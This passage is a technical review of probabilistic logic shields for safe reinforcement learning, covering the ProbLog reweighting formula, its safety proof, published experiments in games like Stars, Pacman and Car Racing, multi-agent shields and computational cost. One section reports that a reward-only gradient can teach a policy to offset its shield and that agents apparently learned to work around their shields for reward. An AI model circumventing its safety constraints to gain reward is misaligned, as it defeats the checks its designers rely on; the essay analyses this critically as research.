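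Early in training, sampling usually works better for a shield than for the digit reader. The shield's query, `safe`, tends to have a substantial probability even then, so random worlds produce informative samples. Sampled gradients are less reliable when almost every world is safe and the training signal depends on rare crashes.

### What this means for a small shield

All of these results describe how the computation needed for inference grows on the worst inputs as the inputs get larger, not how much any particular program needs. Ascari and colleagues' city shield has five actions and sensors for four neighbouring cells, which makes 80 combinations that a computer can go through one by one in well under a millisecond. With 20 independent facts there are about a million worlds, which is still few enough to list once before training begins.

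A class of programs can be hard even if a typical program in it is easy. The hardness proofs build programs that encode arbitrary formulas, so their facts can interact in any way. Safety rules tend to have a simpler structure, because each hazard usually affects only a few actions. A polynomial-time method can still be slow, though. If it takes n<sup>6</sup> steps for n facts, it needs 10<sup>12</sup> steps for 100 facts.

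The bounds depend on how many uncertain facts the ground program contains and how closely the rules connect them. They do not depend on the number of states, which Chatterji and Acar name as a source of the computational load. Computing the exact treewidth is NP-hard, but fast heuristics give an upper bound that is often low enough to show that inference is manageable. If the bound is too high to show this, the designer can compile the program and check the size of the circuit.

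## How a ProbLog program changes an agent's choice of action

A compiled circuit gives the probability that each action is safe. A probabilistic logic shield uses these probabilities to change the agent's policy, and the agent draws its action from the changed policy. Yang and colleagues worked out a formula for the change and a way to train an agent through it.

### From safety probabilities to a new policy

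The ProbLog program behind such a shield has the same three parts as the two-ghost program: an annotated disjunction for the policy, sensor facts for the current state, and safety rules. The rules stay fixed, while neural networks update the probabilities in the other two parts at every step. The policy network supplies the probabilities in the annotated disjunction, and a second network computes those of the sensor facts from a camera image or similar input.

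The shielded policy is the probability of each action given that the step is safe. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(a | safe) = P(a and safe) / P(safe).

The probability that the agent takes action a and is safe is π(a) × P(safe | a). Writing π⁺ for the shielded policy gives the reweighting formula:

π⁺(a) = π(a) × P(safe | a) / P(safe).

P(safe) is the average safety of the actions, weighted by how often the policy takes them. Actions that are safer than this average become more likely, and the others become less likely. For the two-ghost program, the calculation is:

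| Action | Old probability | P(safe given the action) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| do nothing | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| left | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| right | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

The products add up to P(safe) = 0.5, and dividing each by 0.5 gives the last column. The new policy is safe with probability 0.4 × 1 + 0.24 × 0.2 + 0.36 × 0.9 = 0.772.

The agent still moves left about a quarter of the time, although that move has an 80% chance of being unsafe. To see why, suppose we sample from the shielded policy by drawing an action from the old policy and ghost positions from the sensor probabilities, then redrawing both whenever the action would end in a crash. We keep a move left whenever the sampled left cell is empty, even though the real cell may contain a ghost.

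A shield that rejected every action with a risk above 50% would leave only doing nothing and moving right, each with probability 0.5, and the agent would be safe with probability 0.95. An agent that always took the safest action would never move. The reweighting formula keeps more of the policy's preferences than either of these, and it removes an action only if its safety is 0. If every action's safety is either 0 or 1, the formula gives the same policy as a shield that rejects unsafe actions and redraws.

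The formula has little effect on a policy that strongly prefers a dangerous action. If the agent moved left with probability 0.99 and did nothing with probability 0.01, the shield would lower the probability of moving left only to 0.95, and safety would rise from 0.208 to 0.238. The shield also can't make the agent take an action that has probability 0 in the old policy. If every action the policy might take is certain to be unsafe, P(safe) is 0 and the formula is undefined, so the designer needs a fallback.

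### Why the shielded policy is never less safe

Yang and colleagues prove that shielding never lowers the safety of a policy in any state, as measured by the program itself. Let s(a) stand for P(safe | a). Inserting the reweighting formula into the definition of a policy's safety gives

P⁺(safe) = Σ π⁺(a) s(a) = Σ π(a) s(a)² / Σ π(a) s(a).

The numerator is the mean of s² under the old policy, and the denominator is the mean of s, which is P(safe). The mean of a square minus the square of the mean is the variance, and a variance is never negative. The numerator is therefore at least P(safe)², and so P⁺(safe) ≥ P(safe). (Yang and colleagues use Jensen's inequality for this step.)

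Written out with the variance, the proof also gives the exact improvement:

P⁺(safe) − P(safe) = Var(s) / P(safe).

In the two-ghost program, the variance is 0.136, and dividing it by 0.5 gives 0.272, the difference between 0.772 and 0.5. The improvement is zero if all actions are equally dangerous. For example, if the agent can only move left or right and there is a ghost on each side with probability 0.9, the shield changes nothing and the agent is safe with probability 0.1. This example is an exception to Chatterji and Acar's statement that shielding makes a policy strictly safer whenever the policy violates the shield's rules.

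### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee sets no minimum level of safety, and it relies on the program's own numbers. If the sensor probabilities or the rules are wrong, shielding can make the agent less safe in reality.

The proof also covers only a single decision. If an agent is safe with probability 0.99 at every step, its probability of getting through 200 steps without an accident is 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 0.13. The proof compares two policies in the same state, but in practice they lead the agent to different states. For example, a corridor might have a slightly risky exit and a dead end where ghosts will later trap the agent. A shield that evaluates only the next step shifts probability towards the dead end, because the next step in that direction is safe. Over a whole episode, the shielded agent can therefore be less safe than the unshielded one.

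Ascari and colleagues saw the effects of this short-sightedness on the smaller of their two city maps, where inertia makes the agent repeat its previous action with probability 0.3. A warning about the next cell may therefore come too late. Shields that evaluate whole manoeuvres reduced violations by 75% to 98% compared with the one-step shield.

Other kinds of shield also have difficulty limiting the total risk of an episode. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) study shields that reject an action if it is much riskier than the safest one available. In one of their examples, two actions each pass this test, but an agent that takes both exceeds the permitted total risk of 10%. They also prove that no shield can enforce such a limit without interfering with some policy that already respects it. Suppose an agent enters one of two rooms with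 equal probability, each room has a safe action and a fatal one, and the limit is 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms respects the limit, but a policy that takes it in both does not. When the agent chooses the fatal action in one room, a shield cannot distinguish these policies, because it never observes what the agent would have done in the other.

### Learning through the shield

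Yang and colleagues train the policy network with a policy gradient method, which adjusts the network's parameters to make successful actions more likely. For an agent without a shield, the direction of each adjustment is

Σ<sub>t</sub> Ψ<sub>t</sub> ∇ log π(a<sub>t</sub>|s<sub>t</sub>),

where Ψ<sub>t</sub> estimates how good the return was after action a<sub>t</sub>, and ∇ is the derivative with respect to the parameters. Since the shielded policy is the one that chooses the actions, Yang and colleagues replace π with π⁺. They call the result the shielded policy gradient. Taking logarithms in the reweighting formula shows what has changed:

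log π⁺(a) = log π(a) + log P(safe | a) − log P(safe).

The second term does not depend on the policy network. The third does, and a backward pass through the circuit gives its derivative.

This gradient is based only on reward, so it can teach the network to cancel the shield. Suppose that moving left in the two-ghost program earns the most. The network can get the shielded agent to move left 60% of the time again, with the other two actions at 20% each, by raising its own probability of moving left from 0.6 to about 0.88. It can offset the shield in this way for any action whose safety is above 0. Yang and colleagues recognise that the gradient may encourage unsafe actions with a high return.

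They therefore add a safety loss, −log P⁺(safe). It is 0 for a completely safe policy and grows without limit as the policy's safety approaches 0. In the two-ghost program it is 0.69 for the old policy and 0.26 for the shielded one. The gradient that reduces this loss is the safety gradient, and the full direction of adjustment is

Σ<sub>t</sub> [Ψ<sub>t</sub> ∇ log π⁺(a<sub>t</sub>|s<sub>t</sub>) + α ∇ log P⁺(safe|s<sub>t</sub>)].

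The number α sets the weight of the safety gradient. The formula in the paper has a minus sign before α, which is right only if the training algorithm minimises the safety term as a loss. In the published version, Yang and colleagues describe the goal as maximising a weighted sum of safety and return. An agent trained this way will still accept a risk if the return is high enough.

The safety gradient does not depend on accidents, because the circuit gives the safety of every available action, including those the agent has not tried. Training can therefore reduce the probability of moving left before the agent has ever moved left. Both gradients account only for the steps that the program covers. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) adapts them to a longer horizon by using the probability of staying safe for a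 given number of steps.

Yang and colleagues claim that their method converges to an optimal policy if the agent has perfect safety information in every state. Each action is then known to be either safe or unsafe, and the shield removes the unsafe ones. The resulting policy has safety 1 and a safety loss of 0, so only the shielded policy gradient remains. This gradient has the same form as an ordinary policy gradient, so they apply a standard convergence theorem.

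The argument holds only if every state has at least one safe action with positive probability, and for neural networks the theorem guarantees only a local optimum. More importantly, the claim does not cover noisy sensors or uncertain rules, which are the main reasons for using a probabilistic shield. The evidence for those cases comes from experiments.

### The experiments of 2023

Yang and colleagues tested their method in three simple games:

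- In Stars, the agent collects stars on a 15 × 15 grid and must avoid stationary fires.
- In Pacman, the fires are ghosts that move.
- In Car Racing, a car must follow a track without driving onto the grass.

Each game had an easier and a harder version. In the harder version of Stars, the agent slipped sideways in 10% of its moves. The harder Pacman had two ghosts instead of one, and the harder racing track had more bends. Every agent trained for 600,000 steps, and Yang and colleagues ran each experiment with five random seeds. They reused the same map in all episodes, so the results do not show how well the agents would do on new maps.

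They compared their agent with an unshielded one and with one whose shield rejected unsafe actions. All three learned with PPO (proximal policy optimisation). The two shields had the same rules and the same sensors. The sensors were either perfect or neural networks with an accuracy above 99%. The rejecting shield rounded each sensor probability to 0 or 1. The table gives the total number of safety violations during training, scaled so that 1 is a fixed maximum for each configuration.

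| Configuration | No shield | Rejecting, perfect sensors | Probabilistic, perfect sensors | Rejecting, noisy sensors | Probabilistic, noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, easier | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Stars, harder | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Pacman, easier | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Pacman, harder | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Car Racing, easier | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
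| Car Racing, harder | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

With perfect sensors, the averages are 0.78 without a shield, 0.58 with the rejecting shield and 0.34 with the probabilistic one. The probabilistic shield improved safety without lowering the average return, which was 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as without a shield. The average return with the rejecting shield was 0.60. Yang and colleagues tried five values of α for each configuration and reported the one they judged safest, which makes their method look somewhat better than it is.

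These numbers hardly support the paper's conclusion that rounding the sensor readings harms safety. The average gap between the two shields is 0.24 with perfect sensors, where there is nothing to round, and 0.23 with noisy ones. Sensors that are right more than 99% of the time are probably too accurate to show the advantage of using probabilities directly.

The Car Racing results suggest that the difference comes from training. The rules forbid turning left or accelerating when there is grass on the left but not on the right, and turning right or accelerating when the sides are swapped. With perfect sensors, both shields forbid the same actions, yet the agent with the rejecting shield had about four times as many violations as the other shielded agent, and did worse than the unshielded one. Yang and colleagues argue that the sensors do not capture the car's inertia, so an agent has to take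 slightly unsafe actions to learn how the car behaves. This cannot be the whole explanation, because their own shield also removes those actions when the sensors are perfect. A more likely cause is the mismatch discussed earlier, in which the training algorithm does not account for the rejecting shield.

The probabilistic shield prevented few accidents in Pacman. In the easier configuration, it reduced violations from about 6,400 to about 4,600, which is still one every 130 steps. The shielded agent had the same number with perfect sensors, so sensor noise cannot be the cause. With perfect sensors, the shield gives a forbidden action probability 0 as long as a safe one is available. The remaining collisions must have happened when the agent had no safe action left, or when the rules classified an unsafe action as safe. The program looked two steps ahead, and looking three steps ahead reduced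 violations further but took much more computation.

Yang and colleagues also trained agents with only one of the two gradients. When sensors were noisy, violations averaged 0.55 with the safety gradient alone, 0.49 with the shielded policy gradient alone and 0.33 with both. In the easier version of Stars, the agent without the safety gradient had a return of 0.95 and violations of 0.29. Adding the safety gradient reduced the return to 0.74 and violations to 0.01. This is consistent with the agent without the safety gradient having learned to work around its shield to collect more stars.

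But the benefit varied. Adding the safety gradient to the shielded policy gradient made almost no difference in Pacman. In the easier Car Racing configuration with perfect sensors, it reduced violations from 0.58 to 0.21. This is puzzling because, by the convergence argument, the safety loss is always 0 there. Random variation between runs or an implementation detail may be responsible. The agent with only the safety gradient did best in that configuration, with violations of 0.14 and the maximum return of 1.00.

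With noisy sensors, raising the safety weight α from 0.5 to 5 in the harder Car Racing configuration increased violations from 0.17 to 0.77 and reduced the return from 0.74 to 0.21. The best value was between 0.1 and 1 in most configurations, so a designer has to tune α for each task.

### Shields for MiniHack

Debot, Venturato and colleagues later released software that makes it easier to build these shields for agents in MiniHack, a collection of small dungeon levels based on the computer game NetHack (*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). A designer writes the safety rules in a ProbLog file and also writes a function that turns an observation into sensor values.

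In one example, an agent's policy assigns probability 0.7 to moving right, 0.1 to moving left and 0.2 to moving down. There is lava on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The shield lowers the probability of moving right to 0.19 and raises the probability of moving down to 0.56. As a result, the probability that the agent acts safely rises from 0.36 to 0.8.

The software comes with four levels. In one, the agent walks along a cliff of lava, and in another it crosses a slippery floor with lava in random places. In the third, monsters chase the agent. In the fourth, the agent has to find a key to open a door, and the shield steers it toward fetching the key first, which saves effort. The rules in this last level are advice on doing the task well, although the program still labels the recommended actions safe.

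Because the shield is separate from the policy network, users can add lava or monsters, or replace the rules, without retraining the agent. Debot and colleagues write that the agent's safety remains guaranteed after such changes. That guarantee extends only to dangers the rules and sensors cover. All the sensors in their work are perfect. According to *NeSy MiniHack*, the project's web page, shielded agents learned faster and died much less often during training than unshielded ones. The paper is a demonstration and gives no figures for this, so it adds little to the evidence from 2023.

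### Several agents and a wider meaning of "safe"

Chatterji and Acar extended the method to several agents that learn at the same time. Each agent has its own policy and its own ProbLog program, and the reweighting formula applies to each agent separately. The joint policy counts as at least as safe as before if every agent's policy is at least as safe as before according to that agent's own shield. A combination of actions can still cause an accident, such as when two drones each correctly detect that a cell is empty and then both fly into it.

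They also adapted the method to Q-learning, in which an agent learns a value for each action instead of adjusting a policy directly. This version adds the safety loss to the usual training objective. In a test where a cart had to balance a pole without leaving the middle of the screen, it made no clear difference to safety, which was already high. With PPO, the unshielded agent reached a safety of 0.88, while the shielded agents were almost perfectly safe within ten episodes but earned less reward.

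Chatterji and Acar define safe learning as learning while satisfying a set of formal rules as well as possible. The rules may express social norms or a preferred outcome of a game, and in most of their experiments "safe" has little to do with harm. In one of the games, the stag hunt, two players each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. If both choose the stag, each earns 5 points, but a player who hunts the stag alone loses points. A hare brings a small, certain reward. Agents without shields settled on hares and earned about 2 points per round.

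With a shield that declares the hare unsafe, both agents always hunted the stag and earned 5 points. They didn't have to learn this, because the rule gives the hare a safety of 0 and the reweighting formula therefore gives it a new probability of 0.

A second shield was meant to make each agent choose the stag 60% of the time, which is another equilibrium of the game. For each action, a sensor fact gives the difference between the target frequency and the agent's frequency over its last 50 choices, and the shield uses this difference as the probability that the action is unsafe. Chatterji and Acar report that agents with this shield chose the stag 58% of the time.

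The shield described in the paper cannot explain this result. If an agent has hunted the stag in 80% of its recent choices, it is 20 percentage points above the target for stags and 20 points below the target for hares. Both actions then have a safety of 0.8, so reweighting leaves the policy unchanged. The same happens at every other frequency, and the safety gradient is always 0. Either the experiment used a different definition from the one in the paper, or something else produced the effect.

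The most informative experiment is a version of the stag hunt on a 5 × 5 grid, where two agents spend 200 steps looking for one stag and two plants. Each agent earns 10 points if they catch the stag together, loses 2 for attacking it alone, and earns 2 for a plant. The weak shield treats not attacking as unsafe when both agents are next to the stag. The strong shield also requires an agent to approach the stag and then wait for its partner. The table shows averages per episode.

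| Shield | Plants harvested | Stags caught | Failed solo attacks | Reward in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 14 |
| Weak | 18.7 | 12.8 | 14.3 | 68 |
| Strong | 11.3 | 77.3 | 11.1 | 387 |

The strong shield multiplied the reward by almost 30, but its rules are a nearly complete strategy for the game. The experiment therefore shows that a ProbLog program can pass a designer's knowledge to learning agents. It is not evidence that the agents became safer in the everyday sense, because both shields at least doubled failed solo attacks, the only event in the game that makes agents lose points.

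In groups of five, Chatterji and Acar shielded only some of the agents. Cooperation increased with the number of shielded agents, and the effect was strongest when all agents shared the same neural networks, because what the shielded agents learned also changed the behaviour of the others. In one game, each agent could pay into a common pot that was multiplied by a random factor and divided equally. When the factor averaged 0.5, paying in lost the group money on average, but shields that always required payment still raised cooperation, and the average reward fell.

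## How the cost grows with sensors, actions, agents and look-ahead

Chatterji and Acar write that solving probabilistic logic programs takes a lot of computation as the state and action spaces grow, but they give no running times. One can test this claim on published shield programs by changing one part of a program at a time and seeing how the circuit changes. For shields that check a single step, the amount of computation depends on how many sensor facts the program has and how the rules connect them, while the number of states has little effect.

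### States and sensors

The Stars game of Yang and colleagues uses a 15 × 15 grid. If each cell can be empty or hold a star or a fire, there are more than 10<sup>107</sup> possible layouts. The shield has five actions and four sensor facts, one for each neighbouring cell, which makes 5 × 2<sup>4</sup> = 80 possible worlds. Its coordinates are relative to the agent, so `fire(0,1)` always means there is fire in the cell above. A larger grid would not change the program or its circuit.

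The same holds for other shields. In the grid version of the stag hunt, the policy network receives 150 numbers, six for each of the 25 cells, while the shield has six sensors. The car in Car Racing can have infinitely many positions and speeds, but its shield has three grass sensors and therefore 40 possible worlds.

Suppose a designer instead wrote one fire fact for each of the 225 cells, along with the agent's position and rules for where each move leads. Inference need not become much harder, even though there would be 2<sup>225</sup> combinations of fires, far too many to list. If the program states the agent's position as a certain fact, ProbLog reasons backward from the query and reaches only the neighbouring cells. However, the ground program then changes whenever the agent moves, so the system has to compile it again or store one circuit per position. If the position is an annotated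 disjunction with 225 alternatives, a single circuit can cover all positions. It needs 1,125 branches, one for each pair of position and action, and each branch checks at most one fire, so the circuit grows in proportion to the number of cells.

The size of the environment matters more when a rule connects many parts of it, as in the earlier rule that a cell is dangerous if it leads to a dangerous cell. Sudoku is another example. In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Dastani and Wang (2026) trained an agent to fill in Sudoku boards made of images of digits. A 5 × 5 board has 25 cells with five possible digits each, which gives 125 statements, and the rules of the game become 782 clauses. Their system compiles these rules into a decision diagram before training, and they note that the diagram can grow exponentially with the number of statements and constraints.

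*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) argues that scaling depends on the problem's representation and structure, on what one wants to compute and on how exact the answer must be. The Stars shield and the Sudoku diagram represent their games differently, and the Sudoku rules connect far more statements to each other. The Stars shield is the easier of the two, but one could not tell this from the number of states alone.

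### Actions

Adding more actions takes little extra computation if each action has its own hazards. For example, the earlier ghost circuit gains three connections for each added direction with its own ghost, so it would have 301 connections with 100 directions.

If an action has d parts with m settings each, there are m<sup>d</sup> possible actions, so the number grows exponentially with the number of parts. In Car Racing, five settings each for steering, gas and braking would give 125 actions, and 11 settings each would give 1,331. A robot arm with seven joints and five settings per joint would have 78,125. Yang and colleagues avoid this growth by allowing only five actions, but none combines two controls, so their car can't brake while it turns.

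Another option is to give each control its own annotated disjunction:

```
0.5::steer(left); 0.5::steer(straight).
0.5::gas(on);     0.5::gas(off).
crash :- steer(left), gas(on), grass(left).
```

Three controls with five settings each then need 15 alternatives instead of 125. This works if the policy network chooses each control independently, but shielding usually makes the controls dependent. If grass is certain to be on the left, the shield rules out steering left with gas and gives the other three combinations above a probability of 1/3 each. The car now steers left and uses gas with probability 1/3 each, but drawing the two controls separately from these probabilities would still combine them in 1/9 of cases. Avoiding this means drawing the steering first, entering the result as evidence and then drawing the gas, which takes one evaluation of the circuit per control.

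The circuit's size depends on the rules. For a limit on the total power of seven motors, the compiler can handle the motors one at a time, because it needs only a running total. An arbitrary list of forbidden combinations may need a separate branch for almost every entry.

Han and colleagues tested Yang and colleagues' method as a comparison on boards with up to 125 actions. They measured violations rather than running time. As the image boards grew from 2 × 2 to 5 × 5, the share of episodes with at least one violation rose from 16.1% to 53.7%. Longer episodes may explain part of the increase, since a larger board takes more moves to fill. The agents also had to learn what the images meant, so the result doesn't show that inference failed with 125 actions.

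Inference time can depend more on how a program describes the policy than on the number of actions. *Neural DNF-MT* (2025) converts trained neural networks into ProbLog programs that choose an agent's actions. These programs are policies, not shields, and they contain a separate annotated disjunction for each situation the network distinguishes. One program for blackjack had only two actions but 58 annotated disjunctions, and 380 inferences took 2,652 seconds, or about 7 seconds each. In a taxi game with 500 states and six actions, ProbLog did not finish one episode within 30 minutes. The rules for that game refer to individual states, and some list more than a hundred states in which they do not apply.

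In a simplified test with up to 18 disjunctions, the running time grew exponentially with their number. If all 18 can apply at once and each has six alternatives, there are 6<sup>18</sup>, or about 10<sup>14</sup>, combinations. But answering a simple query does not require listing them. If the choices are independent, the probability that at least one of them selects a given action is 1 minus a product of 18 numbers. A better circuit would grow slowly, but this would be hard to see in these timings, which probably also include grounding and compilation for each new observation. A shield avoids the problem of many disjunctions because its policy network computes the probabilities for the current state and enters them into a single disjunction.

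### Several agents

Chatterji and Acar give each agent its own ProbLog program and state that the amount of computation therefore grows linearly with the number of agents. They tested groups of two to five. For n agents with k actions each, separate shields have nk actions in total, while a single shield for the whole group has k<sup>n</sup> joint actions. With five agents and five actions each, the separate shields have 25 actions and the single shield has 3,125. If each agent also has four sensors of its own, each separate program has 80 worlds, so the five programs have 400 in total, while the joint program has 80<sup>5</sup>, or about 3.3 billion.

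Compilation can remove much of this difference. If no rule connects the agents, the probability that all of them are safe is the product of their individual probabilities, and the joint circuit is little larger than the five separate ones combined. If five robots drive in a line and each one only has to avoid the robot in front, the compiler can work with neighbouring pairs. The four pairs have 25 combinations of actions each, so 100 combinations are enough. A joint shield needs a lot of computation when its rules connect many agents in many different ways.

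Linear growth also requires that each agent's program stay the same size as agents are added. If every agent has a sensor for every other agent, the group needs n(n − 1) sensors, which is 20 for five agents and 9,900 for 100. Sensors for neighbouring cells avoid this because each agent needs the same number of them regardless of the size of the group. If all agents follow the same rules, they can share one compiled circuit, so only the number of evaluations grows.

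Separate shields cannot enforce rules about actions that agents choose at the same moment. Chatterji and Acar's programs contain facts about the other agent's situation, such as whether it is next to the stag, but not the action it is about to take. Suppose two robots stand on either side of an empty doorway that only one can pass, and each enters with probability 0.5. Because the doorway is empty, each shield leaves its robot's policy unchanged, and the robots collide with probability 0.25. Rules such as "exactly one robot enters" or "at least one guard stays at its post" have the same problem.

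A joint shield can rule out the collision, but the robots then have to coordinate their choices, just as the car had to coordinate steering and gas. One of them must tell the other what it has chosen, or a central computer must choose for both. Without communication, a designer can treat the other robot's policy as a sensor fact:

```
0.5::other_enters.
crash :- act(enter), other_enters.
```

Entering is now safe with probability 0.5 and waiting with probability 1, so reweighting lowers each robot's probability of entering to 1/3. The probability of a collision falls from 1/4 to 1/9. A fixed priority, where one robot always waits when the other is near the door, would reduce it to zero but cause some unnecessary waiting. Both solutions keep the amount of computation linear in this example.

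### Looking further ahead

Yang and colleagues measured how the cost of their Pacman shield changes with the safety horizon. The table gives their results, along with the number of possible worlds for five actions and the given number of sensors. Return and violations use the same scales as before.

| | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | 4 | 12 | 24 | 40 |
| Possible worlds | 80 | 20,480 | 8.4 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 5.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
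| Circuit size | 116 | 1,073 | 8,246 | 373,676 |
| Compilation (seconds) | 0.29 | 0.70 | 1.70 | 15.94 |
| Evaluation (seconds) | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 27.39 |
| Return | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.86 | none given |
| Violations | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.57 | none given |

The number of sensors follows from the geometry of the grid. There are 4d cells exactly d steps away from the agent, so a shield with sensors for all cells up to h steps away needs

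4 × (1 + 2 + … + h) = 2h(h + 1)

of them. At a horizon of ten this would be 220, almost as many as there are cells on the 15 × 15 grid. The size of the environment therefore starts to matter when the horizon approaches it.

For one step, compilation brings no advantage because the circuit is larger than the table of worlds. For four steps, the circuit is about 15 million times smaller than the table, but 45 times larger than the circuit for three steps. Yang and colleagues conclude that circuit size and inference time grow exponentially with the horizon. Adding a second step of look-ahead reduced violations by about a fifth and adding a third reduced them by about an eighth, but each added step made evaluation roughly eight times slower.

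However, the rules of the two-step program do not require a circuit of this size. In that program, the agent moves once and then stays where it is, and a ghost counts as present in every cell it could have reached. Once the action is known, the agent is safe exactly when certain cells contain no ghost at the start. If it stays put, these are all 12 cells with sensors. If it moves right, they are the cell it enters and six others within two steps of that cell. With p<sub>i</sub> for the probability of a ghost in cell i, this gives

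P(safe | right) = (1 − p<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − p<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − p<sub>7</sub>).

A circuit with one such product for each action has 50 connections, compared with the reported size of 1,073. For a horizon of h steps, the same construction needs 10h² + 2h + 6 connections, which is 102 for three steps and 174 for four. Yang and colleagues give only the two-step program, so the longer ones may contain something that makes them harder. If they follow the same pattern, the exponential growth comes from the encoding or the compiler, and a designer could avoid it.

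The two-step program also has too few sensors for its own assumptions. A ghost three cells to the right can reach the agent in two steps if the agent moves right and then waits, but the program has no fact for that cell, so it treats the cell as empty. As a result, it tends to rate moving as safer than staying. If each cell holds a ghost with probability 0.1, staying is safe with probability 0.9<sup>12</sup> ≈ 0.28 and moving right with probability 0.9<sup>7</sup> ≈ 0.48. With sensors for all cells up to three steps away, both actions would depend on 12 cells and be equally safe. Covering two steps fully therefore takes 24 sensors, the number the table lists for three steps.

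More realistic look-ahead is harder. An agent that keeps moving has 5<sup>h</sup> possible action sequences over h steps, or 625 for four steps. If it follows a fixed plan and the ghosts move independently, each ghost still contributes its own factor to the product. But if the agent reacts to what it sees, one ghost can drive it towards another, so the program can no longer treat the ghosts separately. The program would also have to specify how the agent's policy responds to situations that have not yet occurred.

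Computation grows differently for shields that have a complete model of the environment. They can compute the risk over h steps from the risk over h − 1 steps, so each further step adds the same amount of work, but they must repeat it for every state. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks 100 steps ahead by default, using a model learned during training, and updates the shield every 1,000 episodes. The concern about large state spaces applies more directly to these shields than to the local ProbLog programs. Ascari and colleagues avoid both kinds of work by learning long-term safety from experience.

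### How long a decision takes

Yang and colleagues do not say what the evaluation times in the table measure. They could be for one state, which would make them the time per decision, or for one of the batches of 512 states on which the policy network was trained. The difference matters a great deal for training time. After every 2,048 of the 600,000 training steps, the algorithm went through the collected data 15 times in batches of 512, for a total of about 17,600 batches.

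| Safety horizon | If the time is per decision: 600,000 decisions | If the time is per batch: 17,600 batches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.7 hours | 3 minutes |
| 2 steps | 13 hours | 23 minutes |
| 3 steps | 4.6 days | 3.2 hours |
| 4 steps | 190 days | 5.6 days |

The first column of times excludes network updates and the second excludes decisions, so actual training would take longer in both cases. Either reading could explain why there is no learning result for four steps, especially with five runs per experiment.

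The same uncertainty affects use on a robot. A robot that acts ten times per second has 100 milliseconds for its sensors, policy network and shield together. If the times are per decision, one step of look-ahead takes 10 milliseconds and two steps take 80, which leaves only 20 for the sensors and policy network. Three steps would take about 670 milliseconds. If the times are per batch, dividing them by 512 would underestimate the time for one decision, because software that visits the nodes of a circuit one by one can take almost as long for one state as for many.

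Whatever the times measure, they are 73 to 86 microseconds per unit of circuit size at every horizon, so they grow in proportion to the circuit, as expected. The software was probably slow. At the speed KLay reached on an ordinary processor for its circuit with 1.1 million nodes, a circuit of 373,676 nodes would take about 6 milliseconds. At that speed, the four-step shield might fit into a budget of 100 milliseconds even without a smaller circuit.

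Newer timings of ProbLog shields are hard to find. Debot and colleagues give none for their MiniHack shields, although a shield with four lava sensors should be about as fast as the one-step shield in the table. Other kinds of shield suggest what speeds are achievable. Heck and colleagues report an average of less than 4 milliseconds per query, including simulator time, for a shield that works during the episode, even with episodes of 200 steps. Longer episodes slowed their shield more than anything else they varied.

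*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) reports the time for one call to the shield, which includes updating its estimate of the current state but excludes the agent's controller and the simulator. On an aircraft taxiing task, a shield that tracked a single probability distribution over states took 9.4 microseconds on average. One that used sampling took 21.2 milliseconds, and one that solved optimisation problems to obtain bounds took 83.1 milliseconds. On a larger refuelling task, the first stayed below a millisecond, the second took 383.9 milliseconds, and the third was infeasible.

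These figures are averages, but the designer of a robot with a fixed deadline also needs to know how long the slowest call takes. With a compiled circuit, a full evaluation performs the same additions and multiplications for any sensor readings, so the time per decision varies little and the designer can measure it before the robot starts to move.

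## Ways of lowering the cost

If the circuit for a set of safety rules is too large to build or too slow to evaluate, a designer can accept an approximate probability, use symmetry in the rules, run the circuit on faster hardware, or move the look-ahead out of the ProbLog program. For a shield, the direction of an error matters as much as its size, because overestimating an action's danger loses some reward, while underestimating it can cause an accident.

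### Sampling

Sampling estimates a probability as the share of random worlds in which the query is true. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error. With N independent worlds, the probability that the share is off by ε or more is at most

2e<sup>−2Nε²</sup>.

Setting this to 0.05 and solving for N gives

N = ln(2/0.05) / (2ε²) ≈ 1.84 / ε².

Estimating a probability with an error below 0.01 at 95% confidence takes about 18,400 sampled worlds, and halving the error takes four times as many. Adding facts to the program makes each world slower to sample but does not increase the number of worlds needed.

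A shield needs one estimate per action, but it can use the same sampled worlds for all of them because the agent's choice does not change where the ghosts are now. Getting all five estimates within 0.01 with 95% confidence raises the number of worlds to about 26,500, because the 5% chance of failure has to cover five possible errors. That is a lot of sampling for a single decision, and the shield has to repeat it whenever the sensor readings change.

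Rare hazards need far more samples because the error has to be small relative to the risk. Estimating a small risk P to within 10% of its value requires about 400 crashes, and a crash occurs on average once in every 1/P worlds. This takes about 3,500 worlds for a risk of 0.1 and about 384,000 for a risk of 0.001.

A shield with a fixed threshold needs less computation, because it only has to check that the risk is below the threshold. If N sampled worlds contain no crash, the risk is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, since a risk of 3/N would produce at least one crash 95% of the time. So 3,000 worlds without a crash show, with the same confidence, that the risk is below about 0.1%.

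Sampling also needs a stopping rule that works for probabilities near 0 and 1. Kimmig draws worlds in batches of 1,000 and stops when the 95% confidence interval is narrow enough. Her program computes the interval's width in proportion to √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the current estimate and N is the number of worlds sampled. If the first batch contains no crash, p and the computed width are both 0, so the program stops and reports no risk. For a crash with probability 0.001, this happens in 37% of runs. In her experiments, sampling did stop after one batch for a query with probability close to 1, whatever precision she asked for. The probability of safety is often close to 1 too, so a shield should use Hoeffding's formula or the 3/N rule instead.

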